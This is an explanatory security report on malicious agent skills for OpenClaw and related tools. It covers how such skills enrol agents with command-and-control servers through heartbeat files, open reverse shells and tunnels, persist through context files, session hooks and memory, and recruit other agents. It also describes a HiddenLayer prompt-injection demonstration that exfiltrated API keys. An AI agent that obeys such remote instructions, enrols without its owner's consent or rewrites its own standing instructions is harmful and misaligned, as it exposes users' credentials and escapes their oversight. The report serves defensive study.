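# How malicious skills connect AI agents to command-and-control servers and remote tunnels

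## What are agent skills, command-and-control servers and remote tunnels?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a shell (command line), a browser or email. Users extend their agents with skills, which are folders of instructions and optional code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Strangers write many of these skills and publish them on open sites. Some are malicious and can connect the agent, or the computer it runs on, to an outsider who directs it remotely.

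Suppose that a user installs a small skill that renames photographs by date. The skill works, but its instruction file also includes steps for the agent to register with a web address, supposedly for updates, and to fetch new tasks from that address every half hour and complete them. The agent follows these instructions just as it follows the ones about photographs. A stranger can now leave a task on the server, such as listing the documents folder and sending back the result, and the agent will do it the next time it connects, while the user sees only the renamed photographs.

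A command-and-control (C2) server is a server from which an attacker sends orders to compromised machines or agents and collects the results. Enrolment is when an agent registers with such a server and begins to accept its tasks. Each later contact, in which the agent asks for new tasks, is a check-in. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) lists C2 enrolment among the goals of malicious skills found on public sites, but only three of the 82 disguised skills confirmed in the study fell into its category for C2 and remote tunnels.

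### What an agent host holds

The agent host is the computer, virtual machine or container on which an agent runs. It can accumulate extensive access to a user's accounts, as OpenClaw, the open-source assistant involved in most of the documented cases, shows. Rudolph (2026), writing on the project's behalf in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, describes two everyday uses. In one, an agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the other, the user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the answer and replies. These uses require a logged-in mailbox and the ability to send messages in the user's name.

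The guided setup in OpenClaw 2.0 also begins by scanning the machine for AI access the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in or an API key (a secret string that lets a program use an online service), according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). Any working computer accumulates other credentials too. *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) lists what password-stealing malware takes from such a machine: saved passwords, browser cookies that keep a user logged in to websites, developers' tokens, and the keys to remote servers and cloud accounts.

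Organisations used to secure these systems separately. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece of November 2026, attributes the danger to one assistant now having access to them all. The shell matters most for what follows, because an agent with an unrestricted shell can run any command the user could type.

### How an agent loads a skill, and with what privileges

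Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the skill format and published it as an open standard in late 2025, according to *Weaponizing autonomy*, a page by the security vendor ThreatDown. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor, OpenCode and OpenClaw all accept the format. As Meller points out, a malicious skill can therefore move between products.

The main file in a skill's folder is a text file called SKILL.md. It has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by free-form instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The standard places no restrictions on the instructions, so an author can include "run this command first" as well as advice on formatting.

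An agent does not read every skill in full. When a session starts, the agent program puts a list of the available skills into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Each entry consists of a name, a description and a file location. OpenClaw gives the exact cost of this list in its documentation of May 2026:

characters = 195 + Σ (97 + name + description + location)

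The sum runs over the skills, and each word stands for the length of the field it names. Ten skills whose three fields total 150 characters per skill add 2,665 characters, or roughly 670 tokens, the units in which models process text. That is short enough to include in every conversation. When a request seems to match a description, the model opens the full SKILL.md and follows it. Etteib and colleagues stress that the model makes this choice on its own. The skill's author writes the description and so strongly influences when the skill loads. OpenClaw also watches the skill folders by default and picks up a changed SKILL.md in the middle of a session, so the text a user read before installation may differ from what the agent reads a week later.

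An agent normally has its user's privileges because operating systems grant permissions to a user account, and programs that the user starts inherit them. If the agent runs a script from a skill folder, the script can read the same files and open the same connections as the user. ThreatDown adds that security software often overlooks the agent because it is legitimate and trusted. The company sells a product against this problem, but its claim is plausible because agents run shell commands and contact new websites in normal use.

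A skill can do damage without containing a script. Etteib and colleagues distinguish code-level attacks, in which the machine executes malicious code, from instruction-level attacks, in which the model follows malicious instructions written in prose. Instruction-level attacks resemble prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from a third party as if it were an instruction from its user. Defences against prompt injection mostly try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data such as web pages. This does not work for skills, because a skill is itself a set of instructions, and a malicious line sits among dozens of legitimate ones.

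The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, can require the user's consent before a tool runs. But a skill can bypass MCP by directing the agent to the shell or to the skill's own scripts. Meller therefore calls some users' expectation that MCP will protect them a misconception.

### OpenClaw, ClawHub and the heartbeat

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, released OpenClaw in late 2025, originally under the name Clawdbot. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it by early February 2026. OpenAI hired Steinberger that month and the project passed to an independent foundation, according to Xataka's one-year retrospective, *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*. Xiaomi and LG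 have since built their own agents on top of OpenClaw. Version 2.0 appeared on August 30, 2026, and *v2026.10.1* followed in October with a feature for discovering installed skills.

A registry is a public site from which users install skills. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub, where anyone with a GitHub account could publish in February 2026. ClawHub has since added security scans, including one by the malware-checking service VirusTotal, and shows the results on each skill's page. OpenClaw also has a built-in scanner for dangerous code. According to the May 2026 documentation, this scanner checked the installers for other software that a skill needed, but it did not check skills installed from ClawHub with the ordinary command. In the same document, the project advised users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

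@IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート* reports that version 2.0 added permission modes for each session, a way to confine file access to one working folder, and limits on which hosts may receive protected secrets. In February, McCauley and colleagues had criticised OpenClaw for running commands with full system access and without asking the user. In September, after the 2.0 release, sandboxing (confining a program to a closed environment) was still off by default and commands still ran on the host without prompts, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. The project justifies this by saying that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator, but a skill from ClawHub is written by someone else, whom nobody has vouched for.

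One of two OpenClaw features that recur in the cases is the heartbeat, a scheduled run in which an agent wakes without a user's request and follows standing instructions. OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The default prompt tells the model to read the file HEARTBEAT.md, if it exists, and to "follow it strictly". If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed code word, which the program discards. By default, heartbeats send nothing to the user's chat apps, and the browser interface hides the heartbeat prompts and routine answers, although the stored transcript can still contain them. This spares the owner needless messages, but it also means that an agent running every 30 minutes could contact a stranger's server 48 times a day without the owner seeing anything on screen.

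HEARTBEAT.md and AGENTS.md are context files, local files that the agent program loads into the agent's instructions. McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw builds a new system prompt for each chat session and copies the raw text of several such files into it. The user, the agent and any script the agent runs can edit these files.

### Command and control, and why firewalls let it through

Attackers used command and control long before AI agents existed. In ordinary malware, a hidden program on the infected machine contacts the attacker's server, identifies itself and requests orders. The server replies with an order or with nothing. The program carries out any order, returns the result, and waits a while before making contact again. This lets the attacker decide later what to do with each machine. It also makes the malware harder to detect by inspection, because a scan of the program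 at installation cannot find orders the attacker has not yet written.

The infected machine opens the connection because the attacker usually cannot reach it from outside. A home router shares one public address among all the devices behind it. When a laptop connects to a website, the router records the two endpoints in a table and lets through replies that match the entry. It drops incoming packets that match no entry. Company firewalls are commonly configured to do something similar, refusing outside connections except to a few public services while letting staff open connections to the web.

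Once a connection is open, data flows both ways, so the machine that opened it can take orders from the other side. A machine's check-in with a command-and-control server can look like an ordinary website visit. Firewall rules that block only inbound connections don't stop egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or network. An allowlist restricts egress by having the firewall block connections to any destination not on the list. This is hard to apply to an agent that browses the web for its user, because the agent may need sites that nobody listed in advance.

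OpenClaw's default network settings guard against outside intruders, but they don't affect connections that the agent opens itself. OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, holds the credentials and the connections to chat services, and it normally accepts connections only from the same machine, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. However, OpenClaw's *Security* warns that container installations listen for connections more widely by default.

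### Check-ins, reverse shells and remote tunnels

An attacker can use an outbound connection in three quite different ways, and published accounts sometimes lump them together.

An enrolled agent checks in for tasks. In February 2026, McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this by planting instructions in an agent's HEARTBEAT.md file. At each heartbeat, the agent visited their server, looked for new tasks and carried them out. They planted the instructions through a malicious web page that the user had asked the agent to summarise, so the experiment shows that an agent will take orders from a C2 server, but not how often skills cause this. The contacts are brief, and an order may wait up to half an hour for the next contact. Orders can be written in ordinary prose because the model works out the steps, but the model can also misunderstand or refuse them.

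A reverse shell gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The machine connects to the attacker and attaches its shell to that connection, whereas in a normal remote login the administrator connects to the machine. The agent only starts the process. After that, the attacker types commands and reads their output without going through the model, and keeps access as long as both the process and the connection last.

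A remote tunnel is an outbound connection that lets an outsider reach services on a machine that accepts no inbound connections. A small program on the machine connects to a relay on the internet, and the relay supplies a public address. Traffic to that address passes through the open connection to a local service, such as a web dashboard or a remote desktop. Developers routinely use tunnels to show colleagues an unfinished website on their own laptop, so a tunnel alone is not evidence of an attack. The danger depends on which service the tunnel exposes. Because the tunnel program connects to the service from inside the machine, outsiders can reach even a service that accepts only local connections, and its password may be the last barrier. McCauley and colleagues mention a flaw in early versions of OpenClaw, since repaired, that could remove even that barrier by making the Gateway treat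 relayed traffic as local and skip authentication.

An attacker can use these arrangements in sequence. For example, if an agent checks in every half hour, the attacker can order it to open a reverse shell and then send commands without waiting for the next check-in.

The same kind of skill can also carry out a one-time theft of data, which gives the attacker no way to send the machine new commands. The Twitter skill that Meller found at the top of ClawHub's download ranking in early 2026 listed a fake prerequisite, and its setup links led to a program that VirusTotal flagged as an information stealer for macOS. Etteib and colleagues describe a "deployment preparation" skill that gathers the passwords and private keys in a project folder and uploads them all at once. The harm may last for months, since stolen keys work until someone replaces them.

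Some skills are borderline cases of command and control. Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill that routes the agent's requests through a proxy, an intermediate server that the attacker controls. The attacker can read the requests and alter the replies for as long as the skill is in use, but sends no tasks and has no shell. The researchers class this skill as credential theft. Malicious installers are harder to classify, because the program they download may steal files once or may contact a C2 server for months. Etteib and colleagues give each disguised skill a single primary goal, so their figures could count an installer that leads to C2 contact only as an installer.

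## How does a skill register an agent with an outside server?

A skill can register an agent with a single web request, which the agent makes while following what looks like a setup guide. The best-documented example is ClawSwarm, an online network where AI agents exchange messages and do small jobs for one another, paid in HBAR, the cryptocurrency of the Hedera network. The ClawHub user imaflytok publishes ClawSwarm's skills. In April 2026, the security company Manifold Security counted 30 of these skills, with about 9,800 downloads in total, and described how they registered agents, created cryptocurrency wallets and set up recurring tasks.

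ClawHub's audits of these skills describe how much control the network's operator gains over an agent, but they report no case in which the operator used that control to do harm.

### From setup step to standing instruction

Implexa's *ClawSwarm Agent Skill*, a copy of version 2.0.0 of the skill, opens with the benefits of joining: income, a reputation, storage that lasts between sessions and contact with other agents. A "Quick Start" section follows, and its first step is registration. An agent that has opened the file to carry out a request will probably treat registering as normal, since a skill for a calendar or mail service might also begin with signing in.

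To register, the agent sends the server a name, a short description and a list of capabilities, such as coding or data analysis. A small script in the skill folder can do this automatically. The user may set the three values beforehand. If not, the script looks for a name in IDENTITY.md, a file in the agent's workspace, according to imaflytok's *ClawSwarm*, the registry's listing for version 2.0.0. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm*, the registry's audit page, adds that the script also uses information about the host, so the name can reveal what the computer is called. The audit rates this a minor leak. The list of capabilities is more useful to whoever runs the server, because it shows what kinds of work each agent can do.

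The server replies with an identifier and a secret, a string the agent can later use to prove its identity. The script saves both in ~/.config/clawswarm/credentials.json and restricts the file to the user's own account. The restriction keeps out other people who use the computer, but any program the user runs can still read the file. ClawHub objects that the script stores the secret without warning the user, and that anyone who copied it could impersonate the agent.

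The documentation for version 2.0.0 is also inconsistent about what the secret is for. In its examples, the agent logs in with the identifier and never uses the secret. The documentation describes a directory of all registered agents that anyone can read without logging in. If the server works as documented and the directory shows identifiers, one agent could pose as another.

Registration alone gives the operator little control, since the agent still has to contact the server again to get tasks. The skill therefore has the agent add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, under a heading marked as important. Whenever 30 minutes have passed since the last check, the agent is to fetch a document from the ClawSwarm server, follow the instructions in it and record the time. The server prepares a separate document for each agent, listing that agent's unread notifications, jobs that match its capabilities,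 posts to respond to and HBAR it could earn.

OpenClaw's default prompt instructs the model to follow HEARTBEAT.md strictly, and this entry in HEARTBEAT.md instructs it to follow a document on someone else's server. The remote document thus gains much of the local file's authority, although the user has never seen it and it may change before the next check-in. The model can still refuse a particular instruction, but it has already been told that instructions from this source are part of its routine.

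The jobs can be ordinary. In imaflytok's *ClawSwarm Jobs*, an agent claims a job, does the work and submits a description of the result. One sample job offers 25 HBAR for collecting and summarising a month of figures on ten Hedera exchanges. Prices run from 1 HBAR for simple monitoring to more than 200 for building a whole system. Agents can also post jobs for other agents, which the skill advertises as "no humans required". An enrolled agent may therefore receive text from other members as well as from the operator, and joining requires no credentials.

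### Why accounts differ on the check-in interval

Some accounts of ClawSwarm give a check-in every 30 minutes and others every four hours, probably because they describe different versions of the skill. ClawKit's copy, *clawswarm*, has no version number and uses the four-hour interval. It appears to be older than version 2.0.0, since it mentions six message channels and the later text mentions 16. Several companion skills by the same publisher also use four hours, including imaflytok's *Heartbeat Pro*, which is meant to make heartbeats more useful, and ClawHub's *OADP Beacon*, which makes an agent discoverable by others. An agent's HEARTBEAT.md could contain entries from more than one skill.

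| Skill | Interval | What the agent does at a check-in |
|---|---|---|
| ClawSwarm, apparently earlier text | 4 hours | Reads recent messages, lists open jobs, reports that it is online |
| ClawSwarm 2.0.0 | 30 minutes | Fetches a personal document and follows its instructions |
| Heartbeat Pro | 4 hours | Looks for other agents, lists open jobs, reads recent messages |
| OADP Beacon | 4 hours | Counts the open jobs |

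The shorter interval allows up to eight times as many contacts, or four times as many if the agent wakes only once an hour. The older text also gives the agent nowhere to record its last check, so the model would have to use whatever else it remembered to judge whether four hours had passed. The real interval could then drift from the written one.

Where the steps are written matters more than the interval. In the apparently earlier text, all three steps are in a file on the user's machine. A user who opened HEARTBEAT.md could see what the agent would request, although the messages it fetched might still contain prompt injections. In version 2.0.0, the local file contains only an instruction to fetch the steps and follow them, and the operator decides what the steps are. A user who approved the older skill and then updated it would have a skill with a much broader scope than the one they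 agreed to.

### Wallets and companion skills

The sample code in imaflytok's wallet skill, *Clawswarm Wallet*, generates a private key, the secret that authorises payments from a wallet, and saves it in a local file called agent-wallet.json. The agent then sends the server only its Hedera account number, first to register the wallet and then to verify ownership. This does not support Manifold's account, in which agents hand over the keys to their new wallets, though another of the 30 skills may work differently.

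The key is still badly protected. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Agent Wallet*, the registry's audit of this skill, criticises the sample code for printing the key on the screen and storing it unencrypted, and advises using only disposable or test wallets. The unencrypted file is a larger problem for an agent that also follows ClawSwarm's heartbeat, because the server could instruct the agent to upload it.

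Other skills in the family offer an unrelated function but also mention the network. Heartbeat Pro checks whether websites are running and logs the agent's uptime. However, all three regular steps in its "Quick Setup" involve finding agents or reading from the ClawSwarm server, and the text then recommends registration. imaflytok's *Agent Security* checks a workspace for exposed secrets and unsafe file permissions. The registry's scanner found references to the ClawSwarm server in it and flagged them as having no clear purpose in a tool that audits local files.

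Some of these references are hidden markers from the Open Agent Discovery Protocol (OADP), a scheme for advertising agent networks in web pages and files. A marker is a comment that browsers don't display. It gives the address of a network and sometimes the addresses for registration and presence signals. ClawHub's *Agent Treasury*, an audit of a tool for managing an agent's money, found a marker that the tool didn't need and warned that it could lead an agent platform to register itself or accept outside coordination.

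A comment cannot register anything by itself, and software that doesn't support OADP would ignore it. A language model's response is harder to predict. OADP Beacon places its marker in AGENTS.md and describes it as having no effect on the agent's behaviour. But McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw copies the raw text of such context files into the model's instructions, so the model may well see the comment that a human reader would miss. It is not known whether models ever act on it.

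Users can read on OADP Beacon's page what the skill adds to AGENTS.md and HEARTBEAT.md before they run it. But ClawHub's scan of *OADP Beacon* (2026) found that its script sends the computer's hostname to the server and looks at the ClawSwarm credentials file, which the skill's metadata does not declare. The scan also found an exaggerated claim that every session will start with the agent visible on the network. The script only adds text to files and does not change how the agent starts.

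### How many agents joined?

The 9,800 downloads are a poor measure of how many agents enrolled. A download only copies files, and to enrol, an agent must then load the skill, register, add the heartbeat entry and follow it. Some downloads may come from security scanners or sites that copy skills, and one person may download several of the 30 skills.

ClawHub counts installs separately from downloads, and the install counts are far lower. Version 2.0.0 of the main ClawSwarm skill had 450 downloads and no installs in April 2026. Agent Security had about 1,200 downloads and eight installs, Heartbeat Pro had 536 and seven, and ClawSwarm Jobs had 15 and none. Together, the four had roughly 2,200 downloads and 15 installs. The install count may miss people who downloaded the files by hand or pasted the text into their agent, as suggested in the main skill.

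The network's own advertising also suggests a small membership. Version 2.0.0 advertises at least 66 active agents, and a starter kit, imaflytok's *Agent Economy*, gives the figure as 54. Even the larger figure is less than one per cent of the downloads, and a publisher trying to attract members has no obvious reason to understate it. The skill does not define "active", so fewer agents may check in regularly.

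### The registry's audit

ClawHub's audit page for ClawSwarm lists six findings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner, two of them rated high. One is that the agent hands control to content that the server can change at any time and tailor to each agent. The other is that the skill presents this content as an authoritative briefing to obey on a schedule, which the audit calls a "command-and-control pattern". A medium-rated finding is that the text persuades agents by first attracting them with earnings and reputation, then making regular obedience to the server a condition of staying active.

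The scanner gives the command-and-control finding a confidence of 99 per cent. This estimate applies to the pattern in the text and does not measure the likelihood of misuse by the operator.

On the same page, 65 of 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal rate the skill clean. The two results are compatible because antivirus engines mainly look for harmful code, and the part of ClawSwarm that matters is a sentence in English. Its files otherwise contain ordinary web requests and a short script that works as described.

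The April listing showed a less favourable verdict from VirusTotal, "Suspicious". That label may have come from Code Insight, VirusTotal's analysis of what a skill's contents do. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically approves benign skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawSwarm therefore carried a warning and stayed available.

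ClawHub also rescans active skills every day, in case a harmless one has turned malicious. These scans check the skill, but the operator of ClawSwarm 2.0.0 can change what agents do by editing documents on the server, without changing the skill.

### The "wake-up" skill

Two months before the ClawSwarm reports, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described a skill called wake-up, which connects agents to a "collective consciousness". The skill registers the agent and installs a HEARTBEAT.md file, which the agent processes every four hours. VirusTotal calls the site behind the skill a command-and-control server. Agents receive new instructions from the site and upload short texts called fragments to it.

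The enrolment sequence is much the same as ClawSwarm's, but the skill's text addresses the agent far more directly. cgallic's *wake-up*, a copy of the skill's text, introduces the network as a door that is "Not for humans". It then gives the agent a five-minute procedure to carry out immediately. The agent registers with a name and a description, stores the key it receives, submits a thought and gets one back from another agent. Finally, it adds a check-in every four to six hours to its recurring tasks.

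At each check-in, the agent reads at least three fragments by other members and contributes one of its own. It also looks for votes on how the network is run. All these steps are written in the skill, as in the apparently earlier version of ClawSwarm, and this copy doesn't instruct the agent to follow whatever the server sends. VirusTotal's label therefore fits the copied text less well than it would fit ClawSwarm 2.0.0. But the skill instructs the agent to let the fragments influence its next thought, and any member can write a fragment. A hostile member could therefore try a prompt injection on every agent that reads its fragment.

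VirusTotal singled out the wake-up skill for its recruitment of other agents, calling it a "semantic worm". A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but this skill spreads through persuasion. An agent is supposed to mention the network naturally when a conversation with another agent turns to subjects such as consciousness. New members can name the agent that referred them, and the server records who recruited whom in what the text calls an "infection tree".

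VirusTotal thought the skill was currently an art project or a social experiment, but worried that an agent inside a company might start recommending unknown software to employees, who would trust it as a colleague's tool. It published no count of agents that had joined through a recommendation, so the term "worm" so far describes only the skill's instructions. According to the copied text, there are more than 70 members.

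To recruit agents, ClawSwarm version 2.0.0 instead offers payments: 10 HBAR for each new agent that registers and introduces itself, 15 for a review and 25 for mentioning the network on other platforms. The text marks these tasks as optional.

### When is joining such a network an attack?

The operators of both networks publish a lot about them. ClawSwarm's skills document the requests an agent makes, and imaflytok and cgallic each link to source code. ClawHub's scanner found that the main ClawSwarm skill does what it claims, and according to the audit, it connects agents to the network openly. The wake-up text forbids agents from sharing private information about their users. Many harmless programs, from mail clients to games, also register with a server and contact it regularly.

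Reviewers don't always object to this pattern. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawswarm* (2026) examined a different project with the same name, whose agents also register with a server and fetch tasks from it. The review rated the skill safe, though it noted that text from other agents could carry prompt injections.

However, the machine's owner may not have agreed to any of this. The model decides by itself when to open a skill, and it can register within seconds of doing so. ClawSwarm's phrase "No approval needed" may only mean that the network accepts every applicant, but an agent deciding whether to ask its user could take it to mean that it doesn't have to. Even an owner who read the skill and agreed could not have seen the instructions that the server would send a month later.

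How much the user is told depends on the skill. Anyone who reads the main ClawSwarm skill's page before installing it knows that the agent will join a network and take advice from it. A Heartbeat Pro user can find this out, but only by noticing that the setup steps are more about a network than the agent's own heartbeats. Agent Treasury doesn't explain its marker to the user. This is the clearest failure to disclose, but the hidden marker gives the operator far less control than the openly described heartbeat in version 2.0.0.

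Asking the operator first is technically easy, as imaflytok's own work shows. In ClawHub's *OADP Agent Discovery*, an agent may look for networks by reading public web pages, but it sends them nothing. It can register only after its operator has checked the network and added it to a trusted list. By default, the agent then reveals nothing about itself when it makes contact, and the approval expires after seven days unless the agent can verify the network again.

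Other networks use weaker forms of consent. The skill for an imageboard, a discussion site where agents post, must ask the owner whether to switch on a regular heartbeat. ClawHub flagged it anyway because the heartbeat would run instructions from the site every two to six hours. Implexa's *TikClaws runtime index* treats an owner's request to join as sufficient permission and tells the agent not to ask again. That seems fair for registration, which the owner requested, but it is harder to read the request as permission for every later task.

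Registration sends little data in all these cases. ClawSwarm receives a name, a description, a list of capabilities and perhaps an account number, while wake-up receives only a name and a description. A hostname could help an attacker recognise a company's machine, but registration does not upload passwords or documents. Judged by registration alone, both networks would look like ordinary online services with somewhat careless privacy practices. The data agents send afterwards is harder to assess because it depends on the jobs they accept and the posts they write.

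ClawSwarm 2.0.0 does worst on control over later tasks. The operator can change the instructions at any time, and so could anyone who broke into the server or took over its address. ClawHub's April listing describes this as "open-ended authority" over the agent. The personal documents also make outside checks difficult. A researcher could register a test agent and receive harmless jobs for weeks without learning what the server was sending to an agent with access to a company's code.

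Instructions from a server can also reach an agent indirectly, through a saved file. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Real-Time Client* audit describes a messaging tool that can save incoming messages to a file in the agent's workspace. ClawHub calls the tool "disclosed" and does not object to its basic purpose, but it warns users not to let an agent automatically obey the file's contents. Otherwise, any member who can send a message could give the agent orders.

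By the definition of enrolment used here, ClawSwarm 2.0.0 enrols agents with a server that can command them. There is no comparable evidence that its operator meant to attack anyone, and the paid jobs and public documentation make a clumsy attempt to build a marketplace at least as plausible. Good intentions would not fully protect the owner of an agent host, because the server could be sold or broken into, and the heartbeat entry would remain on the agent's machine even if the skill were deleted. ClawHub's advice applies whatever the operator intended. It recommends treating the heartbeat as untrusted content and having the user approve each post, message, job, use of credentials and anything that involves money.

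## Why can the connection outlast the skill, and how is it removed?

Deleting a skill does not undo what the agent did while following it. According to *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw's manual for its skill commands, uninstalling a skill deletes its folder and its entry in the lockfile, a record of installed skills. By default, the agent notices the change on its next turn. If the agent has already followed the skill's instructions to add a line to HEARTBEAT.md, that line stays, and the agent will act on it at the next heartbeat.

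An uninstall can also miss part of the skill itself. OpenClaw keeps some skills in one agent's workspace, the folder that holds that agent's files, and others in a folder that several agents share, so the owner has to uninstall from the right folder. Owners can also keep a personal skill library on the Gateway. If they remove a skill from that library, sessions that had already selected a version of the skill keep that version.

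### Where a standing instruction can live

A standing instruction takes effect again without a new request from the user. It may be prose for the model to follow or a command for the machine to run.

| Place | What triggers it | After the skill folder is gone |
|---|---|---|
| HEARTBEAT.md | Each heartbeat; ordinary chats can load it too | The entry stays |
| AGENTS.md and SOUL.md | Each new session | The added lines stay |
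| BOOT.md | Each start of the Gateway, if the owner has enabled this feature | The instructions stay |
| Scheduled job | The set time | The job stays |
| Session hook | The start of a session | The hook stays |
| Stored memory | The agent loads or looks up its memories | The false memory stays |
| Background process | Nothing more, since it is already running | It runs until someone stops it or the machine restarts |

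A leftover entry can still work after the skill is deleted if the entry itself contains the steps. ClawSwarm's heartbeat entry, for example, contains a server address, so the agent can follow it without the skill. An entry that only refers to a file in the skill folder will fail once the folder is gone, unless the agent finds another copy.

OpenClaw's July 2026 security guide warns that scheduled jobs "keep running after the original chat/task ends" and advises owners to deny the scheduling tool to any agent that handles untrusted content. OpenClaw already blocks other people who message the agent from using the tool, but this does not stop a malicious skill, because the skill's instructions take effect in the owner's session. Even without the tool, an agent with an unrestricted shell can use the operating system's scheduler.

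An attacker can also hide instructions in an agent's memory, which is a less obvious place. When McCauley and colleagues tested OpenClaw, it stored users' memories in a plain text file. They used a prompt injection to change the file, and the agent then wrote only in capital letters in every chat. Any user would notice that, but a false memory that the user likes the agent to check a certain website every morning would be much harder to spot.

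OpenClaw agents can also write their own skills, which take effect immediately. An agent could therefore copy a malicious instruction into one of these skills, where it would remain under a different name after the original skill is removed. OpenClaw saves earlier versions of these skills and records whether the agent or the user made each change, so an owner can look for such copies.

An agent carries out the instructions in BOOT.md when the Gateway starts. According to OpenClaw's *Bundled hooks*, each run uses a temporary session that OpenClaw cleans up afterwards, so an investigator may find less about the run in the saved transcripts than about an ordinary chat.

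Once a background process has started, it can run without the model. VirusTotal found a skill for prediction markets whose hidden remote connection could stay open after the agent finished its task and exited. Restarting the machine ends such a process, but a scheduled job or a hook could start it again. A login key that an attacker has added to the machine also remains after the skill is deleted.

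### "devinism" and the session hook

The skill "devinism" was advertised as the first AI religion and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread among agents. Its installation instructions had the user download and run a script. VirusTotal found that the script copied the skill into the local skills folder and wrote reminders into AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's personality. OpenClaw loads both files whenever the agent runs. Deleting the skill folder may leave the reminders in place, where the agent would keep reading them.

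VirusTotal calls this a "cognitive rootkit", after a kind of malware that hides deep inside an operating system. The name fits because the added lines are hard to remove, but it exaggerates how well they are hidden, since anyone who opens the two files can read them. The skill is also not an example of command and control, because VirusTotal describes no server that sends it orders, and the content appears to be a joke or an experiment. But an attacker could add an instruction to check in with a server to the same two files, and that instruction would also remain after the skill was removed.

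*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called project-init, whose setup script wrote a session hook into a Claude Code settings file. A session hook is a command that an agent program runs automatically when a session begins. Every new session then downloaded code from the attacker and ran it, even if the user never used project-init again. The attacker could change the code between sessions.

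Unlike the devinism entries in AGENTS.md, which a model can decide not to follow, the hook is run by the agent program without involving the model. A more cautious model would not prevent this attack once the hook is in place. To find the hook, the owner would also have to look in a settings file, which many people never open.

Guo and colleagues present project-init alongside skills that rewrite an agent's identity or goals. In one of those skills, a helper script edited the agent's prompt so that its stated purpose became serving the skill author's project. They put 12 of the 703 malicious skills they collected in this broader group of attacks on the agent's own controls. Two accounts published 81 per cent of the collection, so the small share may reflect those two publishers more than attackers in general.

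Older methods of persistence also work from within a skill. Researchers generated test skills whose scripts tried to survive by changing, for example, the operating system's schedule or the shell's startup files. In a closed container, 144 of 161 showed at least one of the expected behaviours when an agent used them. Their software could revise a failed skill up to three times, so the figure shows that such skills are easy to build but doesn't measure how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed.

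### HiddenLayer's heartbeat demonstration

In the February 2026 demonstration by McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer, a prompt injection led an agent to download and run a script from the researchers' server. The injection imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses for the model's own reasoning, which made the model more likely to accept it. The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md that made the agent request tasks from the server every 30 minutes.

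The researchers also added a second trigger, a greeting from the user, so they didn't have to wait for the next heartbeat. They then posted a task telling the agent to send them the file containing its API keys and messaging tokens, and the agent did so at its next contact. They could have chosen a different task at any point after the installation.

After one successful injection from the web page, each new system prompt included the altered HEARTBEAT.md, so starting a new chat did not remove the bad instruction, as it usually would.

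The attack began with a web page, but everything after the change to HEARTBEAT.md would work the same way if a skill had made that change. A skill can probably get the line written more easily, because the agent already treats the skill's text as instructions, so the text doesn't have to be disguised as the model's own reasoning. ClawSwarm and wake-up both openly include a request for a heartbeat entry.

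The researchers gave no success rate for their attack. OpenClaw has since added defences. A newer model might refuse an obviously malicious line, but it is less likely to refuse one that looks like a routine check for updates.

### Should an agent be able to rewrite its own instructions?

McCauley and colleagues propose applying an operating-system rule called "write xor execute" to agents. The rule lets a program write to an area of memory or run code from it, but not both at once, so an attacker who writes code there can't run it. Similarly, an agent should not be able to change the files that supply its own standing instructions. The user would have to approve any change to the system prompt, skills or tools, and the agent could not bypass that approval.

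OpenClaw already protects some of its settings like this. According to the July guide, the tool agents use to change the Gateway's configuration accepts only a short list of low-risk settings and blocks changes to the rules for approving commands. But OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes HEARTBEAT.md as "just a normal file in the agent workspace" and suggests asking the agent to edit it. An owner can even tell the agent to update the file on its own when the checklist becomes outdated.

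The proposed rule would make that feature less convenient, because a user who wanted a daily calendar check would have to confirm the change or type it in. OpenClaw recommends keeping the heartbeat file short and stable, so approval requests should be rare and the inconvenience seems small. An unexpected request would also be a useful warning. However, users who approve every request without reading it would gain little.

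The restriction has to be enforced from outside the agent, because an agent that runs under the user's account with an unrestricted shell can remove a read-only setting the user has put on a file. OpenClaw's sandbox provides a stronger restriction. It can give the agent's tools a read-only view of the workspace, which also disables the tools for editing files. Another OpenClaw option limits file tools to the workspace, but it doesn't protect HEARTBEAT.md and AGENTS.md, which are inside the workspace.

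VirusTotal likewise recommends making context files unchangeable by default, monitoring them and reviewing each edit as if it were code. Monitoring these files would have revealed the devinism reminders and HiddenLayer's heartbeat entry, but not the hook in project-init unless the owner also watched the settings files of other agent programs.

### When a harmless skill changes later

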